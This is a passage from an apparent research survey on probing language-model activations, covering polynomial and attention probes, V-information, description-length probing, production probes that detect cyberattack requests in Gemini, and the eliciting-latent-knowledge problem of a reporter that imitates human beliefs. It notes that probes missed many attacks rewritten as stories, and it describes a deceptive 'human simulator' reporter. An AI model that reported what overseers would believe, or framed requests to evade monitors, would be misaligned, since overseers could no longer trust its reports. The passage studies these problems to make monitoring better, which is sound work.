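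The separate probabilities can also omit how the positions depend on each other. Suppose the diamond and the robber are each equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 2. If their positions are independent, the chance that they share a cell is 0.5. If the robber is carrying the diamond, the chance is 1, but the six probabilities are the same. A quadratic probe given only these probabilities outputs 0.5 in both cases. When Shai and colleagues introduced dependencies between their processes, the networks first learned to represent the processes separately and then, if the dependencies were strong enough, slowly added dimensions. An honest reporter would have to read such extra dimensions too.

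### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor's theorem about polynomial probes offers a principled way to allow products. It starts with two networks that always give the same output. One stores the states of the two locks in its final activation as a and b. The other stores p = a + b and q = a − b. If the first network's output is 2a + b, the second can compute it as 1.5p + 0.5q, so we can't tell from their behaviour which coordinates are the right ones.

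In general, let h and h′ be the two final activations, and let Λ and Λ′ be the matrices that turn them into scores. If we leave out constants, identical outputs mean that for every input

Λ′h′ = Λh

Suppose both activations have d coordinates, both matrices have rank d, and the first network's activations span the whole space. We can then pick d linearly independent rows of Λ, and the same rows of Λ′ are also independent. These rows form two invertible matrices, L and L′, so

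h′ = (L′)⁻¹Lh

A single matrix therefore converts every activation of one network into the corresponding activation of the other. If the scores include constants, the conversion may also include a fixed shift, making it affine.

Suppose a probe reads a property from h. Another probe can read the same property from h′ by first converting h′ back to h. Lee and Kondor argue that a class of probes should contain both probes. Otherwise a researcher might conclude that one network represents the property and the other doesn't, when the networks differ only in their coordinates.

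Some natural restrictions fail this test. For example, a probe that may multiply only one pair of coordinates can compute ab in the first network but not in the second, where ab equals (p² − q²)/4 and requires two squares. In a simulation with 64 coordinates, Lee and Kondor fitted a probe that used only 50 chosen products and powers. After they changed the coordinates, its R² fell to −18.3. A full quadratic probe, with its coefficients converted to the new coordinates, gave the same scores as before, up to rounding error.

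The class of all continuous functions would also pass the test, so Lee and Kondor require the class to be simple as well. Finitely many coefficients must describe every probe, and sums and multiples of probes must stay in the class. The case of a single coordinate, x, shows why only polynomials remain. If the class contains x², it must also contain (x + 1)², because shifting the coordinate turns one into the other. It must then contain their difference, 2x + 1, and so linear functions as well. If the class contained eˣ, rescaling would add e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite number of coefficients could describe them all. ReLU fails for a similar reason, because each shift moves its kink to a new place.

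With several coordinates, a class that contains squares must also contain every product of two coordinates, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. The only remaining classes are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

### What a product costs and what it buys

All those products make a full quadratic probe very large. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the sizes are:

| Probe | Coefficients |
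|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Linear plus one product of two weighted sums | 12,291 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |

A full quadratic probe is a linear probe on all the coordinates and their products. By Cover's formula, it can fit arbitrary labels on up to 8,394,753 examples in general position, 2,049 times as many as the linear probe can. It is also slow to train. When Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell singular words from plural ones in a network with 512 coordinates, the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes and the linear probe took 38 seconds, and their accuracy was almost the same. With 768 coordinates, the full quadratic probe was no longer feasible.

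They therefore prefer the probe in the middle row of the table, which they call rank-one:

score = (u·h + s)(v·h + t) + w·h + c

Their main test was whether a subject and a verb agree in number. If +1 stands for plural and −1 for singular, agreement is the product of the two values. They first trained 30 linear probes for simple grammatical properties in three sizes of the language model Pythia. Applying these to the subject and the verb gave 60 scores, and they trained a second probe on the scores. These are the AUROCs:

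| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one | Gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-one probe because it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training pairs. The linear probe may have done better than guessing only because singular words are common. For instance, if 74% of the agreeing pairs were both singular, a probe that counted singular words could reach an AUROC of 0.74.

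Lee and Kondor always took the subject from one sentence and the verb from another, to keep the probes from using clues about which sentence a word came from. The network never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agree. The rank-one probe computed this itself from two facts that the network had represented separately, which is a clear case of probe-side inference. The gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points therefore measures what the extra product adds to the probe's own computation, and isn't evidence that the linear probe missed something the network had computed.

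A second experiment has a similar limitation. The input to Pythia was a set of statements such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes recovered each truth value, and polynomials of different degrees then combined the probes' scores. XOR of two statements required degree 2 and XOR of all three required degree 3, at every layer tested. But the polynomials received only the three scores as input. If an XOR had been linearly readable elsewhere in the network's activation, as Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B, this test would have missed it.

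### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's premise holds exactly only at the final layer, where a linear map turns activations into outputs. At an earlier layer, one network might store a and b while another stores a and a XOR b. Each can compute the variable it lacks in its next MLP block, so the two can still give identical outputs. But no affine map connects their activations, and a linear probe can read the XOR only from the second network.

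A quadratic probe can read it from both, but degree 2 is not always enough. A third network could store the XOR of three locks, and reading that XOR from three separate bits takes degree 3. A class of probes that had to work under every recoding of this kind could have no limit on its degree. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may obey different or only approximate symmetries, which could justify richer probes.

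There is some evidence that affine maps also work approximately inside networks. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes for toxicity, jailbreaking and three other concepts on Qwen2.5-7B, and used unlabelled text to fit a linear map between its activations and those of Mistral-7B. Without any labels from Mistral, the transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.855 between the two models' middle layers and 0.923 between their last layers. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.98 for jailbreaking, so part of what the models share may be a sensitivity to vocabulary.

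Even at the final layer, the theorem doesn't determine which degree to use, since linear probes and probes of degree 2 or 20 all qualify. It also excludes some probes for a reason that has little to do with coordinates. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units keeps its form under any affine change, because its first layer can absorb the change. It is excluded only because the sum of two such probes may need 2,000 hidden units. Rank-one probes are excluded for the same reason, since adding two of them generally gives two products. Lee and Kondor show that changes of coordinates preserve the rank-one form, but by their definition rank-one probes aren't an admissible class.

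More fundamentally, a probe's answers can survive a change of coordinates whether the network or the probe computed them. If neither of two equivalent networks has computed a XOR b, a quadratic probe can compute it from both and give consistent answers. Degree 2 would admit the honest reporter for the diamond and the robber, and one for the country that the BlueDot network encodes by magnitude, but also the probe that compares words from unrelated sentences. All of them can use the same kind of formula, so no choice of degree can separate them.

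### Probes shaped like the network

The architectural bottleneck principle, which Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids an arbitrary degree by copying the component that reads the activation. Let V be the set of functions that this component can compute. They measure

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where T is the answer, R is the activations, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach. H_V(T) is the same quantity for probes that don't see the activations. Unlike ordinary mutual information, I_V can rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can put the same information into a form that V handles better. Attention-shaped probes could also extract most of the estimated information about English grammar from two models similar to BERT, 89% from ALBERT and 82% from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained network.

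An attention head could answer the question about the robber in one step. Suppose one token's activation holds the probabilities for the diamond and another's holds those for the robber. If the head's two linear maps pick out the three probabilities in each activation, the dot product of their outputs is 0.24. This gives us a reason to allow that particular product without having to choose a degree.

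If the next component is instead an MLP block, the principle allows a very powerful probe. In Shai and colleagues' transformers, these blocks have four times as many hidden units as the activation has coordinates. At a width of 4,096, a probe with the same proportions would have more than 67 million weights in its first layer, about eight times as many as a full quadratic probe. It could easily compute XOR. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a sufficiently expressive component could extract all the information in the activations. A probe of that kind would measure what the network could compute next, including results it never computes.

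Hewitt and Manning's 2019 probe for parse trees, known as the structural probe, has a form designed for one kind of question. The distance it recovers between two words is the number of grammatical links on the path between them. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) writes it, the probe learns a matrix B and computes

distance = √((hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words. The matrix B is a linear map, which is why people often call this a linear probe. But the expression under the root is quadratic and includes products of one word's coordinates with the other's.

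Squared distances can match the distances in a tree exactly. In "Guards protect diamonds", both nouns depend on the verb, so each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. If B puts the verb at (0, 0), "guards" at (1, 0) and "diamonds" at (0, 1), the squared distances are also 1 and 2. The same construction works for a tree of any size if every link has its own perpendicular direction. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also studies an extension called the polar probe, which predicts the type and direction of each link.

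White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether the distance needs a more flexible formula. They replaced it with several nonlinear ones that have the same number of trained weights. The table gives the percentage of grammatical links that the probes recovered from BERT in three of their six languages:

| Distance | Basque | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
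| Original | 58.4 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Polynomial | 50.1 | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | 61.0 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

The polynomial version helped in English and Tamil and did worse in the other four languages. The RBF version was better in all six. If D is the original distance and σ is a constant, the RBF distance is

√(2 − 2exp(−D²/2σ²))

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They point out that the exponential in the RBF probe resembles the one in BERT's attention, which would explain why this probe works best. The RBF probe lies outside Lee and Kondor's hierarchy, since no finite number of coefficients can describe all the functions involved.

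However, the formula always increases with D, so for any given matrix B, the original and RBF distances rank all pairs of words in the same order. The researchers recover the tree by connecting all the words with the smallest total distance, and the links this selects depend only on that order. The original probe could therefore produce every tree that the RBF probe produces, if training found the same B. The improvement must come from how the formula affects training. White and colleagues note that it makes the probe concentrate on nearby words, which helps it find direct links. Their result is a reason to choose a good training objective, but it isn't evidence that a linear B misses syntax that BERT has encoded.

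### Probes that choose which tokens to read

A text has many tokens, so a probe also needs to decide where to look. The simplest methods use the last token or average over all of them. An attention probe learns a second set of weights, q, that decides how much each token counts. With one head, its score is

score = Σⱼ αⱼ(v·hⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

In an attention probe, each token's value v·hⱼ is linear in the activations, but the weights αⱼ also depend on them. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, compared attention probes with simpler ones on two small Gemma models. With eight heads, the attention probes mostly did better than averaging over tokens on one collection of tasks, but on another they weren't clearly better than reading the last token.

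Choosing tokens may look like a harmless addition to a linear probe, because an honest reporter has to find where the network keeps a fact. But it also lets the probe compute XOR. Suppose one token's activation holds the lock bits a and b. A second token never changes. It always has q·h = 0 and a value of −1. For the first token, let q·h = −1.386(a + b) and let the value be 6(a + b):

| Open locks | Weight on first token | Value of first token | Score |
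|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| One | 0.20 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.06 | 12 | −0.24 |

The score is positive exactly when the locks are in different states. When the second lock opens, the token's value doubles, but its weight falls by more than half. A linear probe that averages the two tokens can't do this.

Averaging is a serious practical problem for long texts because it can hide a single suspicious token. Suppose one suspicious token has a value of 10 and every other token has a value of −1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.99. An attention probe that gives the suspicious token q·h = 10, and the others 0, scores 9.5. In a text of a million tokens, however, the others together outweigh the suspicious token, and the probe's score falls to −0.76. Taking the highest value gives 10 in both cases.

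Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Except in the linear versions, their probes first pass each token's activation through an MLP. The one they selected then computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. These are some of the results, with harmless long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

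| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

In the second row, a linear reading of each token was enough to catch nearly all the long attacks once the probe stopped averaging over the whole text. But it raised too many false alarms, and the overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

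### Why a monitor can accept inference

The Gemini probes are monitors meant to catch attacks, so a correct alarm is just as useful if the probe, rather than Gemini, identified the danger. This fits Ivanova and colleagues' point that the right probe depends on the goal. Experts can recognise a request for an attack, so the developers can measure how often a monitor is wrong without knowing how it works. Those measurements don't show whether Gemini itself had recognised an attack, because the MLP and the choice of tokens may have produced the correct classification.

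Lee and Kondor's work includes a task where a monitor should do its own inference. The task is to detect when a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is an XOR of whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses, and a model has no obvious need to compute it. Adding a product term raised the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.976, which is an improvement if the goal is monitoring.

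Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build polynomial monitors one degree at a time. They train a linear probe and freeze it, then train a quadratic term to correct it, then a cubic one, and so on. If the linear score is decisive, the monitor stops, and otherwise it adds the next term. On some categories of harmful prompts, the polynomials were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes, and they matched or beat MLP probes of the same size. Because the terms are trained separately, the researchers can also see how much each degree changed a verdict. A large correction shows that the linear term wasn't enough, though it could come from a fact that the network stores nonlinearly or from the probe combining clues.

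A monitor's error rate applies only to attacks like those it was tested on. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. They could discover this because an automated check could still identify the responses as harmful. In the SmartVault, nobody can label a theft that no person understands, so the guard can't measure how often the monitor's own inferences fail on such thefts. For these cases, a monitor has to use what the predictor has inferred, just as a test of knowledge does.

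## Should the limit be a budget instead of a class of functions?

Restricting reporters to linear probes limits the kind of calculation they can do more than the amount. It excludes a calculation as short as a + b − 2ab but allows a weighted sum of thousands of clues. A budget would allow any kind of function but limit its size, the number of examples it needs, or its running time.

### Paying for the labels

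Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using it. A sender who has a network's activations and the correct labels wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. Both can train the same probe on the labels sent so far. If this probe gives the next label a probability of p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits.

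In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and both sides retrain the probe after each block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ are the weights of a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Each label in the first block takes the full log₂ K bits to encode because no probe has been trained yet.

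Suppose there are 16 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8, and we train probes on two networks. The table shows the probability that each probe gives to the correct labels in a block:

| Labels | Network A: probability | Bits | Network B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
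| Total | | 3.99 | | 7.30 |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so comparing their final accuracy would not show that network B's probe needed more labeled examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It specifies each weight only as precisely as the task requires, so a weight that hardly matters adds almost no bits. The two codes gave similar results.

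They returned to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real parts of speech with random word labels, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results for ELMo, with online code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
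| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels still took far more bits to send. Sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that separated the two tasks, but Voita and Titov found that code length separated them in all ten settings they tried.

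Description length can also correct the odd ranking that linearity gives. Naming two of 5,120 coordinates takes about 24 bits, and the XOR formula, a + b − 2ab, adds a few more. A linear probe with 5,120 different weights takes about 41,000 bits if each weight needs eight. But the XOR probe is only this short if each lock has its own coordinate. If the network stores the state of each lock along a direction that involves every coordinate, the XOR probe needs two lists of 5,120 weights, and its description is longer than the linear probe's.

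A short description also isn't evidence that a probe is reporting an answer rather than computing it. The probe that computes whether any lock is open has two weights and a constant, and a few examples are enough to learn it.

### Repeated words in the test data

Some of the problems that led researchers to measure code length came from their data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 data sets for testing what language models represent about grammar and meaning, and found that in many of them, test items also appeared in the training data. They report that exact memorisation correctly classifies 97.1% of test items for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, the collection that Voita and Titov used.

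Such a test makes a poor network look good, because a probe only needs to recognise the word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore removed the test items that memorisation could solve, and compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with untrained copies. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% of its original value on BERT and by 25% on the untrained copy. An MLP probe's accuracy fell by 10% and 32%. The untrained copies lost more on 11 of the 17 data sets. In four of the other six, memorisation could solve few of the original items.

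They conclude that biased data largely explain why trained and untrained networks scored so similarly, and that description-length probes aren't inherently better at detecting the difference. This weakens the case for using description length to fix the problems with accuracy scores. It doesn't affect the idea of penalizing a probe for its complexity, but cleaner test data wouldn't show whether a probe inferred its answers either.

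### Information that computation can create

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced V-information, the measure behind the architectural bottleneck principle. Here V is a family of permitted readers. V-information is the drop in uncertainty about an answer T that the best reader in V can achieve by looking at the activations R, or H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). Every reader in V must be able to ignore its input, so seeing R can never make the best reader worse.

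V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, and it is proportional to R² when V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise. Several of the probing scores in earlier sections are therefore V-information on a different scale.

Suppose someone intercepts an encrypted message. With unlimited computation they could decrypt it, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But for a reader who can't break the code, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about those plans. Decrypting the message raises its V-information, whereas under the data-processing inequality no processing of the message can raise its mutual information with the plans. V-information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. A reader with realistic computing power can compute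 the product of two large primes, but the product gives that reader very little usable information about the primes.

The two-lock example shows the same effect on a small scale. Let a and b be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let V contain all linear probes trained by logistic regression. Without the activation, the best prediction gives a XOR b a 0.5 probability of being 1, so H_V(T) is 1 bit.

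If the activation contains only a and b, no linear probe does better than one with weights of zero, which always gives 0.5. Raising the weight on a increases the score whenever the front lock is open, but the right answer is yes in half of those cases and no in the other half, so a small change doesn't help. The same is true of b. Because the fitting problem is convex, weights that no small change can improve are the best overall. The V-information is therefore 0 bits, even though the mutual information is 1 bit.

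Now let the network add a coordinate with the product ab. The probe can use the score

k(a + b − 2ab − 0.5)

which is k/2 when the locks differ and −k/2 when they don't. With k = 10, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.993 and costs about 0.01 bits. As k grows the cost approaches zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. The network has created a bit of usable information without learning anything new about the locks.

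### Finding the layer where a network draws a conclusion

V-information can rise from layer to layer, so it seems well suited to finding where a network reaches a conclusion. Researchers could apply one family of readers to every layer and look for the largest rise. The readers are equally powerful at every layer, so the rise must come from the network.

But the result depends on the family. Suppose that the first layer contains a and b, the second adds ab, and the third adds a XOR b itself. This table gives the usable information about a XOR b in bits:

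| Layer | Probe on one coordinate | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, ab | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, ab, a XOR b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quadratic probe finds the conclusion at the first layer, and the linear probe finds it at the second. A probe limited to one coordinate finds most of it at the third, where the network first stores the conclusion as a separate variable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative", and in this example the layer depends on which probe is the observer.

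Even with a fixed family of probes, usable information about a quantity can rise when the network computes the last input needed to predict it, rather than the quantity itself. Suppose a network already represents a cart's position and computes its velocity at layer 8. From that layer onwards, a linear probe can predict the cart's position ten seconds ahead. Usable information about the future position therefore rises sharply at layer 8, even if the network never predicts more than a hundredth of a second ahead. A rise supports the claim that the network did some relevant work between two layers, but researchers need another method to find out what that work was.

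The average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a pointwise version of V-information, which measures how much the input helps on a single example and can be negative. Suppose a diamond disappears in 10% of cases. A reader that ignores the activations gives "gone" a probability of 0.1. A human simulator that sees a normal video might give it 0.01. If there was an undetectable theft, the simulator's pointwise information is log₂(0.01/0.1), or −3.3 bits. The simulator could still have high V-information on average, because such thefts are rare in the test data or nobody can label them.

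### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can try many budgets instead of fixing one in advance. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If one network's frontier lies above another's, its best probes are more accurate at every level of complexity.

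Hewitt and Liang's four part-of-speech probes can be compared by both accuracy and complexity, with complexity measured as accuracy on random labels. The linear probe limited to ten intermediate sums reaches 97.0% accuracy at a complexity of 64.0. The full linear probe reaches 97.2% at 71.2, and the large MLP probe reaches 97.3% at 92.8. The small MLP probe has no advantage over the full linear probe, since it has the same accuracy at a complexity of 80.6. Readers can see how little accuracy the extra complexity adds without having to decide which probe is the right one.

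Pimentel and colleagues show why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own to judge a representation. Judging by accuracy alone turns probing into an ordinary contest to label words well. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is often a one-hot encoding, a vector with a 1 in the coordinate for the current word and 0 everywhere else. The word's identity is the most useful clue for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and a one-hot encoding presents it in the simplest possible form. We would then have to conclude that a numbered list of words represents grammar better than BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

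They also think the tasks are part of the problem. On simple labelling tasks, BERT's frontier was often no better than that of fastText, which ignores context. When the task was to predict a sentence's complete grammatical tree, there was a wide gap between representations with and without context.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues consider the rank of the weight matrix (the number of independent weighted sums it computes) and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size). They also train probes on shuffled labels and measure how many labels the probes can memorise.

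None of these measures reliably shows how much inference a probe does. A yes-or-no linear probe computes one weighted sum, so its rank is 1 whether it reads one stored answer or combines thousands of clues. The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. If a network doubled every coordinate, the same probe would need weights half as large, and its nuclear norm would halve. And as with selectivity, a probe can follow a general rule without memorising anything.

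Description length still requires a choice of measure, because a code has to specify in advance which weights take few bits to encode. Pimentel and colleagues point out that someone could "hack" this assumption to favour whichever probes they liked. Their frontier makes the choice visible, but two researchers with different measures can still draw different frontiers from the same probes.

### When is information explicit?

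Cognitive scientists faced a similar question before anyone trained probes on language models. A system can contain information explicitly, ready for use, or only implicitly, so that the system would have to work it out. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) proposes that a representation is explicit if the system can extract the information in constant time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the size of the representation.

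David Kirsh later illustrated the idea with numbers. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", because a person has to calculate the root. But someone who has memorised the powers of five might recognise the answer immediately. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees and depends on who is using the representation. This is close to V-information, with the user's abilities in place of the family V.

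The constant-time test is too strict for sentences, because longer ones usually take longer to understand. Under the test, a sentence that plainly states a fact might not count as representing it explicitly. The test is too lenient for probes, because any probe of fixed size takes the same number of steps on every activation, even an MLP probe with a million hidden units. To distinguish between fixed-size probes, we need to measure how much computation each one does.

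*The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), which builds on Kirsh's work, argues that code and process can't be separated. If so, we can't tell from an activation alone whether it contains an answer. The onion representations in small recurrent networks, for example, would mean little without the procedure that peels off one token at a time.

Neuroscientists often call information explicit if a linear decoder can extract it. In 2007 James DiCarlo and David Cox described object recognition as a process of untangling. Retinal activity contains the information needed to tell a car from a face, but no weighted sum of that activity can separate the two as they move and turn. Several stages later, in the inferior temporal cortex, a weighted sum of the activity often can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox chose weighted sums partly because a single neuron could plausibly compute one by adding up its inputs and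 firing above a threshold.

The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argue that successful decoding is poor evidence of what a brain represents, because a decoder can use information that the brain never uses. Real neurons may also be able to compute more than weighted sums. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported electrical signals in the dendrites of human cortical neurons that are strongest when the input just passes a threshold and weaken as it grows. A dendrite with this response could compute XOR, because one active input would trigger a strong signal and two would trigger a weaker one. If the neurons that receive a signal in the brain can do this, linear decodability sets the limit too low for the brain, as it does for a transformer whose next component is an MLP block.

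### The probe's budget and the network's

On Kirsh's view, accessibility depends on how much computation the system using the information needs to retrieve it. Here that system is the network. The smallest recurrent networks could retrieve a whole sequence from one activation with their own weights, even though linear and MLP probes almost always failed. The sequence was therefore accessible within the network's budget, but a researcher who considered only the probe's budget would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't have it.

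The network's budget helps keep us from wrongly denying that the network has an answer. It is a poor guard against crediting the network with an answer that the probe computed, because the remaining layers could compute many things that they never do. To avoid that error, we need the probe's contribution to be small, so we also need to limit the probe's budget.

The probe's budget also has to cover two separate costs, for describing the probe and for running it. They can differ enormously:

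| What the reader does | Description | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stored answer from one coordinate | Short | Short |
| Predicts a cart's position from its position and velocity | Short | Short |
| Solves 1,000 equations with learned weights | Long | Fairly short |
| Factors a large number by trying every divisor | Short | Extremely long |

A limit on running time alone would allow the weights for the equations, because most of the computation happened during training. The factoring program is only a few lines long, so a limit on description length alone would allow it. Using both limits would exclude much of what a reader could contribute by itself, and the argument from hard problems would then apply to any answer that no reader could compute within them.

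But no limit on a probe's length or running time can separate the inference about the cart from reading the stored answer. The inference is about as short and quick as honest reading, and it can be shorter if the stored answer lies along a direction that is hard to specify. A budget can limit how much a probe infers, but it can't rule out inference entirely without also ruling out the translation that an honest reporter has to do.

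### Making the human simulator more expensive

Christiano and colleagues want to use a budget to make training select the direct translator over the human simulator. They look for a penalty that is higher for the human simulator, since the two give the same answers on the training examples. Training would then minimise the sum of the errors and this penalty. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since stated the underlying problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and the variables in its environment affect one another.

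One idea is to penalise the reporter's complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while the direct translator only has to locate the predictor's representation of each thing people ask about. A reporter trained on a single question would have even less to translate.

This fails if the predictor's model of the world is very different from ours. For example, the predictor might represent everything as low-level physics. Working out how many people are in the room would then require a translation from fields to atoms to molecules to people, which gets more complicated with each added step. The complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human model, so it stays the same, and for a large enough predictor the human simulator is simpler than the translation.

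Christiano and colleagues use an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks each cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. The translator also takes longer to run because it has to check every cell in a pattern.

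The same can happen with linear probes. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing complexity by the sum of the squared weights, which is also a common penalty in probing. In the earlier example, the probe that judged guards by three clues had weights of 1.39, 1.10 and 1.79, so its penalty is 6.3. Suppose that the predictor also records whether a guard works for thieves, in a coordinate that is 0.1 for yes and 0 for no. If the guards in the training examples show either all three clues or none, and the clues always match the truth, a probe on this coordinate needs a weight of 42.8 to give the same scores, which makes its penalty about 1,830. Training would select the clues, and the probe would miss a thief who had learned to avoid them.

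Another idea is to penalise computation time. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what is happening, while the human simulator has to infer it again from the video. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking through the relevant ones could take longer than imitating a person's reasoning.

Some reasoning, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, takes a lot of computation to imitate. It is hard to find training questions on which this gives the direct translator an advantage. Both reporters would probably fail on questions about encrypted messages. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection weaker than the others, because a clever set of training questions might make honest translation the fastest strategy. They leave finding such a set as an open problem.

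They also consider penalizing a reporter for the computation that the predictor needed to produce the activations the reporter reads. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. The direct translator needs only the earlier activations in which the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. The penalty would also include the reporter's own computation, so that a reporter couldn't lower its penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Mallen and colleagues follow a similar intuition when they prefer the earliest layer at which a probe works well.

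The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favours it over answering honestly.

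In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that limit what a reporter may read instead of what it may compute. One penalises a reporter for using many activations. But predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Assigning each question a small, fixed set of activations could exclude honest reporters, because a predictor might list facts in the order it infers them. The activations that record the diamond's location would then vary from case to case.

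Another proposal is to compress the predictor's activations until they are just sufficient to answer a large set of questions, in the hope of discarding what a reporter needs to imitate people. But the shortest encoding might instead use a human simulator to predict how people would answer, and keep only the details that distinguish one set of answers from another. This would discard everything in the predictor that people don't understand and copy their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a computer could find such an encoding in a reasonable time, since the simplest method lists every possible world. It expects that in practice the best compression would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.
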